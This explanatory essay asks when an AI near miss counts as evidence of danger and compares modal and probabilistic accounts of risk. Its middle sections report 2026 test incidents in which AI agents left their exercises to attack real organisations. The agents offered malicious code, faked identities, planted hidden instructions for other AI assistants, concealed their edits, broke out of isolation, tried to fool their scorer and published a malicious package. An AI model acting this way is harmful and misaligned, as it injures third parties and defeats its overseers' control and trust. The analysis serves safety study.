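# What makes an AI near miss count as evidence of danger

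## What is a near miss, and which AI events are candidates?

An AI near miss is an event in which an AI system went part of the way towards causing serious harm, but the harm did not occur. Airlines and hospitals have collected reports of near misses for decades because serious accidents are too rare to learn much from alone. The best-documented AI candidates date from disclosures in the summer of 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic reported that models under test had attacked real people and organisations over the internet. Some of the attacks failed, and others succeeded but did less damage than they might have.

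How worrying a near miss is seems to depend on how close it came to causing harm, but "close" can mean either that very little would have had to go differently for the harm to happen or that the harm was likely. Philosophers have built a modal account of risk on the first idea and a probabilistic account on the second, and the two can rank the same incidents differently. The ranking matters because an incident may be the earliest clue that a model has an ability nobody had measured, or that a defence is weaker than its builders believed.

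### A definition that takes no side

A near miss is an event in which at least one thing required for a specified harm happened, but the harm did not. The definition does not depend on how much more had to go wrong or how probable that was, so people with opposite views of risk can agree on which events were near misses while disagreeing about how to rank them.

This definition includes some weak cases. A driver who glances at a phone for a second on an empty road has gone part of the way to a fatal crash. It's better to count that as a near miss and rank it low than to require that the harm came "really close", because that requirement would build one of the two meanings of closeness into the definition and settle the argument in advance. The definition does exclude mere hazards. If a model has weak filters but nobody has yet got it to do anything dangerous, that is a hazard and not a near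 miss. A near miss doesn't require intention, since an AI system can go part of the way to a harm while pursuing a different goal.

Whether an event is a near miss depends on which harm is specified. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the term "near-misses" for two attacks by outsiders on its own systems. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to an AI service and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried but failed to get internal data. The March theft did harm METR, and it counts as a near miss only because METR had a worse harm in mind, the loss of sensitive information, which it believes did not happen.

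Calling the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face a near miss also requires naming the worse harm that was avoided. OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers download AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) listed access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets. The event was an actual break-in, but it was a near miss if the harm in question is altered files going out to everyone who downloads from the platform.

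How close an event came to harm also depends on which harm is meant. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent in one of its July tests offered malicious code to a real, public software project. If the harm is that the project accepts the code, one person's approval was missing. If the harm is that the project's users run the code, someone also had to publish a new version after the approval, and people had to install it. On both accounts of risk, the larger harm can't have been closer or more probable than the smaller one, because users can get the code through the project only if the project has accepted it. A writer can always make an incident sound dreadful by choosing a terrible enough harm, and asking which steps were still missing guards against this.

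### Possible worlds and probabilities

A possible world, as philosophers use the phrase, is a complete way things might have gone. The idea makes "could have" precise, and using it doesn't require believing that such worlds exist. Some possible worlds are more like the actual one than others. A world in which the maintainer of that software project is tired, skims the code and approves it, with everything before that moment unchanged, is much more like ours than a world in which the project has no human maintainer. On this view, we judge how nearly the harm happened by finding the most similar world in which it does happen and asking how similar that world is. On the modal account of risk, an outcome is riskier the less the world would have had to differ for it to happen.

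On the probabilistic account, an outcome is riskier the more probable it is, with its severity weighed separately or multiplied in. The usual way to estimate a probability is to count cases, and the result depends on which cases are counted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took actions outside the limits of the exercise in nine of the 43 runs AISI gave it, or about 0.21. Across all 122 runs of the exercise, which used seven different models, such actions occurred in ten, or about 0.08. Both figures are correct, but they use different sets of cases, which statisticians call reference classes. A probability also depends on what one takes as given. The probability that a fresh run ends with malicious code inside a real project is small, because most runs never move toward that outcome. The probability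 is higher given that an agent has already submitted the code and invented people to vouch for it, but nobody has counted enough such cases to say how much higher.

An outcome can be one small change away and still have been unlikely. Suppose a thief gets one try at a four-digit lock and dials 4718 when the code is 4719. One more click of the last wheel would have opened the lock, but the thief's chance of guessing the code was only 1 in 10,000.

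### What a near miss can be evidence of

Even when the harm is named, an event can be evidence of different things. One is capability, meaning what a model can do. A single success is enough to show a capability. Agents got into Hugging Face's systems, so agents of that kind can do it. A failure is much weaker evidence that a capability is missing. AISI's agent didn't get its code accepted, but a similar agent might succeed with another maintainer on another day.

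A model's propensity, as distinct from its capability, is how often it does something it can do, in a stated kind of situation. The situation has to be stated because the rate can differ between situations. A model might attack strangers' software in a fifth of its runs on a hard hacking exercise and never do so while drafting letters. AISI warned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

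Safeguards are anything meant to stop an AI system's action from causing harm, including training, filters, isolation from the internet, monitoring and human review. Training works by changing what the model tends to do, so when a model declines to attack, that is evidence about both its propensity and a safeguard. The other safeguards deal with whatever the model does attempt. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) treats propensity and safeguards separately. It studies why the model attacked, and adds that test environments should be secure enough to prevent harm even when a model tries to cause it.

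For a harm to happen, a model must be able to cause it, must act, and must get past whatever stands in the way. Knowing only that a near miss occurred does not tell us which of these conditions was not met, so we have to look at the individual cases.

### AISI, July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI was comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. An agent here is a model that works through a task by itself, over many steps, using software tools. In ten of the 122 runs, agents left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. There were none in the 44 runs with the other five models.

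One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. It chose a public software project unrelated to the exercise and proposed a change containing malicious code. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press for approval. It sent files and messages to real people, some carrying harmful code, and planted hidden instructions where other developers' AI assistants might read them. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found and used what it had left, so the nine runs in 43 were not all independent.

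A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it opened it in a sealed-off environment built for handling dangerous software, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026). AISI had arranged neither of these checks. On 28 July, its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff ended every run within about an hour of the alert. The model's training may also have played some part. According to a summary of the same report in the security newsletter Risky Bulletin, *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, the model's internal guardrails held it back from more extensive hacking.

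AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, and AISI (2026) repeated this in October. A stricter count might include a few small harms, such as lying to people and getting into a stranger's test environment, and AISI acknowledged that some of the agent's actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. But if the harm in question is malicious code inside software that other people use, the incident is as clear a near miss as any this year. AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

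The incident is hard to interpret as evidence about the model for two reasons. First, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent in a number of runs to conclude, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still went outside the rules. Second, the model's written reasoning described the real maintainers as "personas" belonging to the exercise. In August AISI could not tell how far the model had taken them for real people. Järviniemi and colleagues later investigated this with simulated reruns.

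### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

The OpenAI case is much larger, and it undoubtedly caused harm. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate without permission. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

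METR thinks the main purpose of the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the agents' automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They began looking for a general way to fool the scorer, divided the work among themselves, and reached milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone. METR believes the attack grew out of this effort.

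OpenAI dates the start of the incident to 8 July, after earlier warnings whose significance its staff had not fully grasped. Agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They gained administrator access to some of those systems, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, attributing it to an autonomous AI system. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the incident on 21 July. It said its customers' data was not affected.

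The reason the attack stopped is harder to establish than in AISI's case. Hugging Face was responding to the intrusion that week, but a large share of the agents' runs also ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. If those runs simply reached the end of their allotted time, then a timetable that nobody had designed as a safeguard helped limit the damage.

The breach included at least two near misses for something worse. On 13 July, agents altered a private repository of Hugging Face's code and proposed the change for adoption, but it never reached a release or the live service. Agents also replaced a trusted software component in OpenAI's internal store with a version they controlled. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any other job had run the replacement. If one had, the agents could have run their own commands on the machine their exercise targeted.

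These cases show why the definition of a near miss has to leave out intention. If METR is right about the motive, the agents were targeting the scorer and had no particular interest in Hugging Face's users, which gives some reason to doubt that they were going to poison public downloads. They had still completed much of what poisoning the downloads would have required. The episode is strong evidence of capability but weak evidence of a propensity to sabotage a platform's users, and citing the 700 agents as if they had all intended that harm confuses the two.

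### Anthropic, January to July 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests and found that its models had also got into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents on 30 July. A further search found a fourth, from January, which *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added on 9 September. The four incidents covered seven runs, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each time, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

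The incidents differ a good deal in what the models did and in how things ended:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data; by Anthropic's later account it also deleted records. In all four runs its written reasoning came to recognise the company as real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
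- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The registry's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and ended the attack on its own.
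- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the January incident, broke into third-party systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

The companies suffered real intrusions, so none of the four incidents is a near miss for unauthorised access. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. The PyPI incident is the best candidate for a near miss, if the harm considered is the infection of a large number of machines. The number stayed at 15 partly because the registry's defences, which were built for this purpose, worked fast. The package's name also helped, because it came from a document in the fictional exercise and presumably few real people had any reason to install it. That name was an accident of the exercise, and another exercise might have pointed the model to a name that thousands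 of people type every day.

Anthropic also changed its mind about what the incidents were evidence of. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, because the models had reason to believe what they had been told about the simulation. On that reading, the lesson was about safeguards, since somebody should have checked the connection. By September Anthropic had reached a conclusion about the models' propensities: they had read the evidence in a biased way, dismissing clear signs that the internet was real, and had pursued the task recklessly. The facts about the open connection had not changed, but Anthropic had come to doubt that what a model wrote about its beliefs was a good guide to why it acted. Both lessons can be true, and Anthropic still holds that the incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had worked.

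### What the testers had switched off

In all three cases, the testers had deliberately removed some of the protections used in the companies' public products. They do this to measure the most a model can do, which a filter would hide. The cases differed in which protections were removed and which remained.

| Case | Switched off or left open on purpose | Still in force, or believed to be |
| --- | --- | --- |
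| AISI | The developers' filters against hacking; the barrier to the internet | The models' training; isolation from AISI's other systems; general security monitoring, but none built to watch the test live |
| OpenAI | The filters, standing instructions and automatic review used in its products | Isolation from the internet, which agents got through; security monitoring |
| Anthropic | The filters and monitoring used on its released models | The models' safety training; isolation from the internet, which was missing by mistake |

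The three cases differ in how the AI came to have internet access. AISI had opened the connection by choice, and its agents didn't try to break out of the environment that separated them from its other systems, so its case provides almost no evidence about how well isolation holds. Anthropic wrongly believed it had isolation, which is evidence about how carefully people check their own equipment. Only OpenAI had a barrier to the internet in place, and its agents got through it. Counting these as "three failures of containment in one summer" would obscure the fact that only the OpenAI case bears on whether a model can get through a barrier that people have put up.

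None of the three cases, however, tested the filters on released products. Anthropic maintains that its ordinary safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about its products' guardrails. Both claims may well be right, but they rest on evidence other than these incidents.

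## How does the modal account rank what nearly happened?

The thief who dialled 4718 when the code was 4719 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing right, yet we naturally say that the lock nearly opened. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard based his modal account of risk on judgements like this. In *Risk* (2015), he proposed it as a replacement for the standard, probabilistic theory, which he argued can't account for the sort of risk people mean when they say that something bad could easily have happened.

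### From a harm to a ranking

Suppose a storm loosens a roof tile, and the tile smashes on the pavement a metre behind a woman walking home. To rank this event on the modal account, we first specify the harm, which here is the tile hitting her.

Next we decide which facts to hold fixed when we imagine things going differently. Pritchard calls these the relevant initial conditions. In this case they might be the storm, the loose tile and the woman's decision to walk home along that street. They can't include everything. If we also held fixed the instant the tile came away and her exact position at that instant, the tile would miss her in every remaining world, and no near miss could ever count as close. Hirvelä states in *Metaphysics of risk and luck* (2024) that the conditions must not settle, separately or together, whether the event happens.

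We then order the remaining possible worlds by how much of the actual world would have to change to produce them. In one, she stops for a second to look at her phone. In another, she is on the far side of the road and a freak gust carries the tile across to her. Finally, we find the world most similar to ours in which the tile hits her. The closer that world is to ours, the higher the risk. Here it is the world in which she stops for a second, or one very like it, so the risk was high.

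The definition is short enough to put in symbols. For a world w, let d(w) stand for how different w is from the actual world. For a harm p, let D(p) be the smallest value of d(w) among the worlds where the initial conditions hold and p happens. Then:

p is riskier than q if and only if D(p) < D(q).

*Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) gives much the same definition in words, except that it holds fixed the evidence of the person making the judgement. Philosophers in this debate usually compare equally bad harms, so that severity does not affect the comparison.

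The distances only rank outcomes by how close they came to happening. We can say that the tile came closer to hitting the woman than to hitting a man across the road, but not that it came twice as close. An outcome's rank depends only on the nearest world where it happens, so it makes no difference whether the tile hits her in one nearby world or a million.

Hirvelä concludes from the account that good risk management should make the unwanted possibility more distant from the actual world. With a covered walkway, for example, the tile could hit the woman only in a world where the walkway also gave way, and a world with both failures will normally differ from ours more than a world with one.

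### Two bombs with the same odds

Pritchard argues mainly from two imaginary cases, which Ebert and colleagues set out in full. In both, an evil scientist has hidden a large bomb in a crowded area, nobody can find it in time, and many people will die if it goes off.

Bomb 1 explodes only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw. The odds against this are about 14 million to one.

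Bomb 2 explodes only if three things happen. The weakest horse in the Grand National must win by at least ten furlongs (about two kilometres). The worst team left in the FA Cup, English football's knockout competition, must beat the best by at least ten goals. And the Queen of England must spontaneously choose to speak a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds against all three happening are also 14 million to one.

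On the probabilistic account, the two bombs are equally risky because the odds and the deaths are the same. Pritchard thinks this is plainly wrong and that Bomb 1 is far riskier. For Bomb 1 to explode, a few coloured balls have to fall out of a machine in the right configuration, and a world where they do can be just like ours until the draw. For Bomb 2 to explode, three unrelated strange events have to happen. The nearest world where Bomb 1 explodes is therefore close to ours, while the nearest where Bomb 2 explodes is remote, and only an account based on closeness can distinguish the two risks.

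Ebert and colleagues put the two bomb cases to 105 people in Britain. Most judged the risks equal, and about a third agreed with Pritchard that Bomb 1 was riskier. More people, 55, would rather have faced Bomb 2, while 17 preferred Bomb 1 and 33 had no preference. But 38% of those 55 rated the risks as equal, so some people evidently prefer Bomb 2 for a reason other than a judgement about risk.

Some readers may also not believe the odds. Ebert and colleagues asked a bookmaker for odds on something like the football result and got 5,000 to 1. If all three events had those odds and were independent, the chance of all three happening would be 1 in 125 billion, roughly 9,000 times smaller than the chance of the lottery numbers coming up. A reader with a figure like that in mind will think Bomb 2 less risky for purely probabilistic reasons. Bomb 1 is also much easier to imagine, and psychologists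 have found that people tend to rate an event as more probable when they can imagine it easily.

Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, reply that mental shortcuts of this kind usually lose their influence once people know the relevant facts, and here the reader knows that the probabilities are equal. This answers the point about imagination better than the point about the odds, because a reader may see the stated probabilities without believing them. The bomb cases do establish that two outcomes can be equally probable but not equally close, but they are rather weak evidence that the closer one is riskier.

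### The older idea of safety

The modal account has support beyond a single pair of examples. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, had already argued that safety has a modal rather than a probabilistic structure, and had modelled it using close possible worlds. He was writing about knowledge, for which many philosophers accept a safety condition that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* treats Williamson, Pritchard and Ernest Sosa as the condition's main proponents.

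Lotteries show why such a condition is appealing. *What's Wrong with Modal Conceptions of Luck and Risk* (Yang, 2019) discusses a case of Pritchard's in which a woman holds one ticket in a fair lottery with odds of 14 million to one. After the draw, but before hearing the result, she believes her ticket lost purely because of the odds. She is almost certainly right, yet it seems wrong to say that she *knows* it lost. If she reads the winning numbers in a reliable newspaper, she does know, even though newspapers print wrong numbers more often than once in 14 million times.

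The safety condition explains the difference. When she relies on the odds, there is a very similar world in which her ticket wins but she believes, on the same grounds, that it lost. If she relies on the newspaper instead, her belief in that world is true, because the paper prints her numbers and she believes that she won. Pritchard's account of risk extends this reasoning from false beliefs to harms of every kind.

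Something similar seems to happen in court. Hirvelä and Paterson describe a case in which an unidentified bus injures a pedestrian on a street where the Blue Bus Company owns 75% of the buses. Few people would hold the company liable on that figure alone, but many would if a witness who is right 75% of the time said the bus was blue. Although the probability of error is the same, the witness's evidence connects the company to this particular accident. Hirvelä and Paterson still don't think the modal account gives a definite verdict on the statistical case. We can't tell from the 75% figure how similar to ours the worlds are in which another company's bus was responsible.

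The modal account of risk inherits two logical features from Williamson's notion of safety. Safety is factive, meaning that if someone is safe from a harm, the harm doesn't happen. *Are all truths maximally risky?* (Grossi 2025) borrows Williamson's example that a person who gets shot was not safe from being shot. Safety is also closed under deduction, so someone who is safe from fire and safe from flood is safe from "fire or flood", and the same goes for a list of any length. Williamson had good reason to want closure, because it lets people extend their knowledge by reasoning from many premises, each with a small probability of error. Both features make sense for knowledge, but they lead to the two most serious objections to the modal account as a theory of risk.

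### Who decides what counts as similar?

The thief's lock illustrates a more basic worry than those objections. If we imagine the thief pushing the last wheel one click further, the lock nearly opened, and it would have been much further from opening if the code had been 8031. But if the thief picked a number at random and we imagine a different pick, every code was as easy to pick as every other, so a miss by one digit was no nearer than a miss by four. Pritchard treats the lottery this way, since any set of numbers could come up as easily as any other. It seems to follow that a ticket with five of the six numbers right came no nearer to winning than a ticket with none, though it feels nearer to the person holding it.

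Counting the changes needed for an event to happen doesn't settle how close it came to happening. Ebert and colleagues point out that a bomb with five trigger numbers would arguably be closer to exploding than a bomb with six, since fewer balls have to fall the right way, even if the five numbers came from such a large range that the explosion was far less likely.

3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne maps out Williamsonian safety conditions in epistemology* reports the philosopher John Hawthorne's complaint that people who all say they accept a safety condition mean different things by "close". Some mean similar, some mean what could easily have gone wrong, and others are thinking of chance or normality. Williamson himself is wary of defining closeness independently.

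Hirvelä admits that the choice of initial conditions is vague but thinks people can usually grasp what the context requires, provided they use one set of conditions for everything they compare. This is reasonable when people share a purpose. A roofer looking at the broken tile will hold the roof fixed and vary the passers-by, while the woman's family, wondering whether she should walk home in storms, will hold her habits fixed and vary the roofs. Each question has a sensible answer, but Hirvelä's reply helps much less when people disagree about which one to ask.

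The probabilistic account has the same problem, because it depends on the choice of a reference class, which Yang compares to the choice of relevant worlds. In Yang's example, a person digs up buried treasure. Finding it is certain among people who dig in that exact spot but rare among people who dig anywhere on the island. Similarly, a modal theorist who varies only the digger's mood will reach a different verdict from one who also varies the treasure's location. So the similarity problem gives us no reason to prefer probabilities, but it does mean that "it came very close" is an incomplete claim until the speaker says which facts are held fixed.

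### Was every harm that happened a high risk?

No world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself, so if a harm happens, its distance is zero and its risk was the highest possible, however improbable it was. This is a drawback of making safety factive, which means that no one can have been safe from a harm that happened to them.

Ebert and colleagues think the modal account's consequences for assessing risk are unacceptable. Their example is a person in Western Australia who wants to drill into a wall of a 1970s house and wonders how great the risk is that it contains asbestos. On the modal account, the risk is maximal if the wall contains asbestos and lower if it doesn't. The person therefore can't assess the risk without taking a view on whether the asbestos is there, which is what they don't know. O'Sullivan and Mace (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, add a neighbour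 with the same kind of house, the same evidence and the same plan to drill. Only one of the two walls contains asbestos, so the modal account says that one neighbour runs a higher risk than the other, although both ought to take the same precautions.

Pritchard answered in 2022 by distinguishing the actual risk from the risk it would be reasonable to judge there was, given limited information. He holds that risk is an objective feature of the world, which people with poor evidence can reasonably misjudge. Smith replied the following year that the distinction doesn't make modal risk any more useful. O'Sullivan and Mace explain why. If "the risk is low" implies "there is no asbestos", then people must already be in a position to judge that there is no asbestos to be in a position to judge that the risk is low.

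Smith seems to be right. A surgeon can tell a patient that the risk of a serious complication is low, perhaps 1 in 200, without promising that there will be none. We need a notion of risk that permits this, and the modal one does not. A defender of the modal account could order worlds by their similarity to what the evidence suggests instead of to the actual world. O'Sullivan and Mace note that this would be a substantially different theory and would give up the objectivity Pritchard cares about.

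Grossi accepts and defends the awkward consequence that everything that happens was at high risk of happening. He **argues** that if a bad jumper would fall into a stream on trying to leap across it, and does try, then the risk of falling in was high, whatever the jumper believed. Any event would trivially happen if it happened, so by the same rule every event that does happen was high risk. Grossi also describes John, who has unknowingly lived for more than a month above buried nuclear waste that kills within a month. John is clearly at high risk of dying, and it sounds very odd to add that the risk of there being waste in his garden is low, when the waste is what will kill him.

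The example is less decisive than it looks. We know from the story that the waste is there, so we take it into account when we judge John's risk, and a believer in the probabilistic account can do the same. A surveyor who has only a map and the general frequency of buried waste can properly call the risk low and then turn out to be unlucky. Grossi allows for this by accepting a probabilistic notion of risk alongside the modal one, and holds that people find the consequence absurd because they switch from one notion to the other.

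The consequence is less of a problem for near misses than for decisions, because we already know that the harm didn't happen. The tile doesn't hit the woman in the actual world, so the closest world in which it does can be near or far, and we can try to work out which.

But the trouble returns when we compare near misses with accidents. Suppose the same storm carries a tile across three streets and through the window of a passing bus, where it injures a passenger. On the modal account, this freak injury was riskier than the near miss on the pavement merely because it happened. The trouble also returns with hidden facts that are already settled, such as whether the roof has other loose tiles. As with the asbestos, anyone who wants to assess that risk modally must first take a view on whether there are any.

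### One nearby world or a great many

Because only the nearest world matters on the modal account, the number of nearby worlds that contain the harm makes no difference. Hirvelä imagines a fair twenty-sided die. You lose five euros if it lands on 2, and I lose five euros if it lands on anything above 1. It lands on 1, and we both keep our money. I was obviously at greater risk than you, since nineteen results would have cost me money and only one would have cost you any. On the modal account we were at equal risk, because the nearest world in which the die lands on 2 is as close as the nearest world in which it lands on any number above 1.

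In another of Hirvelä's cases, Yen buys 999,999 of the million tickets in a lottery and Triss buys the last one and wins. On the modal account, the risk that Yen would lose was greater than the risk that Triss would lose, and Yen's extra tickets did nothing to reduce it.

Ebert and colleagues make the same point with a third bomb, which explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up. The odds against that are roughly a billion to one, making Bomb 3 about 80 times less likely to explode than Bomb 1. But it still only requires six balls to fall in a certain way, so the modal account puts Bomb 3 level with Bomb 1 and above Bomb 2, even though Bomb 2 is far more likely to explode than Bomb 3. I doubt that many people would check how many numbered balls were in the machine before choosing to live near Bomb 2.

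These cases depend on the rule that safety is closed, meaning that if the modal risk of each item on a list is low, the modal risk of "at least one of them" is low too. Ebert and colleagues call this checklist reasoning, and they see some merit in it because people do reason that way. Someone worried about being late for a meeting may decide that a breakdown and a traffic jam are each a low risk, and stop worrying. Criminal courts typically apply the standard of proof separately to each element of a charge. In a theft trial, these include whether the defendant took the property, whether the owner had given permission, and whether the defendant meant to keep it. Regulators often ignore any single risk below some threshold.

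Hirvelä and Paterson think the rule is invalid because small risks can add up to a big one, and the arithmetic supports them. If a machine has 100 parts, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing this year, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. On the modal account, however, the risk that at least one part fails is no higher than the risk from the riskiest part. People may have good reasons to ignore small risks, such as lack of time to examine them all, but the combined risk can still be large.

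Grossi replies that the dice and lottery cases rely on probabilistic reasoning, so they can't refute an account of a different notion. This is consistent, but it departs from Pritchard's original aim of replacing the probabilistic account with the modal one. It also leaves a problem for ranking near misses. Suppose a falling tile misses someone by a metre on each of two streets, one packed all day and the other used by one person an hour. If the nearest injury is equally close in both cases, the modal account ranks the two events equally, even though there were many more ways for someone to get hurt on the crowded street.

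### Is closeness only probability under another name?

An obvious repair would be to count the nearby worlds as well as measure the distance to the nearest. Pritchard's earlier theory of luck did something similar, defining an event as lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of the nearest ones. Yang argues that this repair brings probability back in, because we can tell whether an event happens in most or few nearby worlds only by judging how probable it is. A modal theory that counts worlds therefore depends on the probability theory it was supposed to replace.

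A modal theory that doesn't count worlds avoids this charge, but Yang says we then have no reason to care about the distances it measures. If we ran the Bomb 1 lottery 14 million times, we would expect one explosion. It is not clear what we add to this by saying that the explosion could *easily* happen. Yang tests this with a choice between two precautions. Suppose that a disaster has a probability of 0.7. The first precaution makes it depend on a lottery draw, which cuts the probability to 0.0001 but leaves the disaster modally close. The second makes the disaster modally distant but only cuts the probability to 0.1. Anyone whose life was at stake would surely choose the first.

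Yang considers the reply that probability depends on possibility, rather than the other way round. We work out the odds of a dice throw by listing the equally possible outcomes, which already involves a judgement about what could happen. Yang answers that most judgements of frequency don't come from lists of possibilities. For example, we know that an unreliable train seldom arrives on time because we have watched it arrive late.

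Yang's argument shows that closeness shouldn't overrule a known probability, but it has less force when nobody knows the probability. The woman on the pavement has no record of tile accidents to consult, but she can see that a second's delay would have put her under the tile. A single event can reveal modal closeness, at least to someone who understands how the event came about. The probabilistic account addresses whether she should then revise her view of how likely such accidents are.

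### Two ways to amend the account

Ebert and colleagues suggest replacing similarity with normality. On their normic account, an outcome is riskier the less abnormal it would be, given the evidence. An event is abnormal in this sense if it would call for an explanation, not if it is merely rare. When a car fails to start, there must be an explanation, such as a problem with the battery or the fuel. A particular set of lottery numbers needs no such explanation, because some set had to come up. Bomb 1 is therefore riskier than Bomb 2, as Pritchard wanted.

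Many abnormal events happen in the actual world, so a harm can occur even though its normic risk was low. This solves the asbestos problem. O'Sullivan and Mace give two everyday cases in which modal and normic risk differ. If a woman left her office on time to catch a reliable train, the normic risk that she missed it is low, even if she did miss it. If a lactose-intolerant man has eaten a cheese sandwich, the normic risk of a stomach ache is high, even if, unknown to him, the cheese was vegan. On the modal account, the risk is high in the first case and low in the second.

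The normic account still can't separate Bomb 1 from Bomb 3, since neither set of numbers would need explaining. Hirvelä and Paterson add an objection about dry spaghetti, which nearly always breaks into three or more pieces when you bend a strand from both ends. This result, which is said to have perplexed the physicist Richard Feynman, calls for an explanation every time. Its normic risk is therefore low, even for someone who has snapped a hundred strands and knows what the next one will do. Ebert and colleagues favour keeping both the normic and the probabilistic notions of risk, but that leaves open which to use in a given case.

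Hirvelä and Paterson prefer a single hybrid theory that combines closeness with the proportion of worlds in which the harm happens. Each possible world gets a score between 0 and 1 for its similarity to ours, which scores 1. Dividing each score by the total gives that world's share, and the risk of a harm is the sum of the shares of the worlds where it happens. Their example has five worlds, including ours, with scores of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The total is 3, so the shares are about 0.33, 0.23, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.03. A harm that happens only in our world has a risk of 0.33. A harm that doesn't happen here but happens in both of the worlds that scored 0.7 has a risk of 0.47, so on this theory a near miss can be riskier than an accident.

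The hybrid theory also ranks Bomb 1 above the other two, provided that none of the bombs goes off. Its scores obey the ordinary rules of probability, which revives the suspicion that it is a probabilistic theory. Hirvelä and Paterson answer that it also requires nearer worlds to get more weight, which probability theory does not. Grossi objects that this still gives extra weight to whatever actually happened. If a fair die lands on 1, the risk that it would land on 1 comes out slightly higher than the risk of any other number.

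The pure modal account needed only an order of worlds, but the hybrid needs numerical similarity scores, and Hirvelä and Paterson offer no procedure for measuring them. Different scores can reverse the ranking. If the two worlds that scored 0.7 had scored 0.45 instead, the near miss would have a risk of 0.36 and the accident a risk of 0.40.

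## How does the probabilistic account learn from a near miss?

People routinely estimate probabilities, often by counting cases, whereas nobody knows how to measure the similarity scores that the hybrid theory needs. Hirvelä and Paterson reject the probabilistic account, which ranks outcomes by how probable they are, but grant it several virtues. It measures how much riskier one outcome is than another, while the modal account only puts them in order. It also has a rule for combining risks, so that the risk of a fire or a flood is the risk of the fire plus the risk of the flood, minus the risk of both. Its most useful feature for studying near misses is a rule for updating an estimate on new evidence.

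### Whose probability?

Probability can be a feature of the world, or it can depend on what someone knows. A uranium atom's chance of decaying next year is of the first kind, because it would be the same if nobody had ever discovered uranium. The wall of the 1970s house either contains asbestos or doesn't, so no chance of that kind remains. But a surveyor who knows that three in ten such houses contain asbestos, and knows nothing more about this one, can properly put the probability at 0.3. In this second sense, two neighbours with the same evidence run the same risk, even if only one of them has asbestos in the walls.

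With near misses, we also have to say when the person had the evidence. Once we know that a harm didn't happen, its probability on our evidence is zero, so we have to set aside the outcome and ask how likely the harm was, given the failures that had already occurred. *The fair reward problem* (2019) defines a near miss as closer the higher this conditional probability was. By that measure, the thief who dialled 4718 did not come close, because his single guess was very unlikely to be right.

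### When is a near miss evidence of danger?

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 on something mean a probability of 1 in 10. The rule is:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. If D stands for "the system is dangerous", S for "the system is safe" and N for the near miss, and the upright bar means "given", then:

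P(D | N) / P(S | N) = [P(D) / P(S)] × [P(N | D) / P(N | S)].

The woman on the pavement might wonder whether the roof above her is rotten. Before the storm, she would have put the odds that it was rotten at 1:9. A rotten roof sheds a tile in such a storm half the time, and a sound one sheds a tile 1 time in 50. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.02, or 25, so the fallen tile raises the odds from 1:9 to 25:9. She should now put the probability that the roof is rotten at about 74%.

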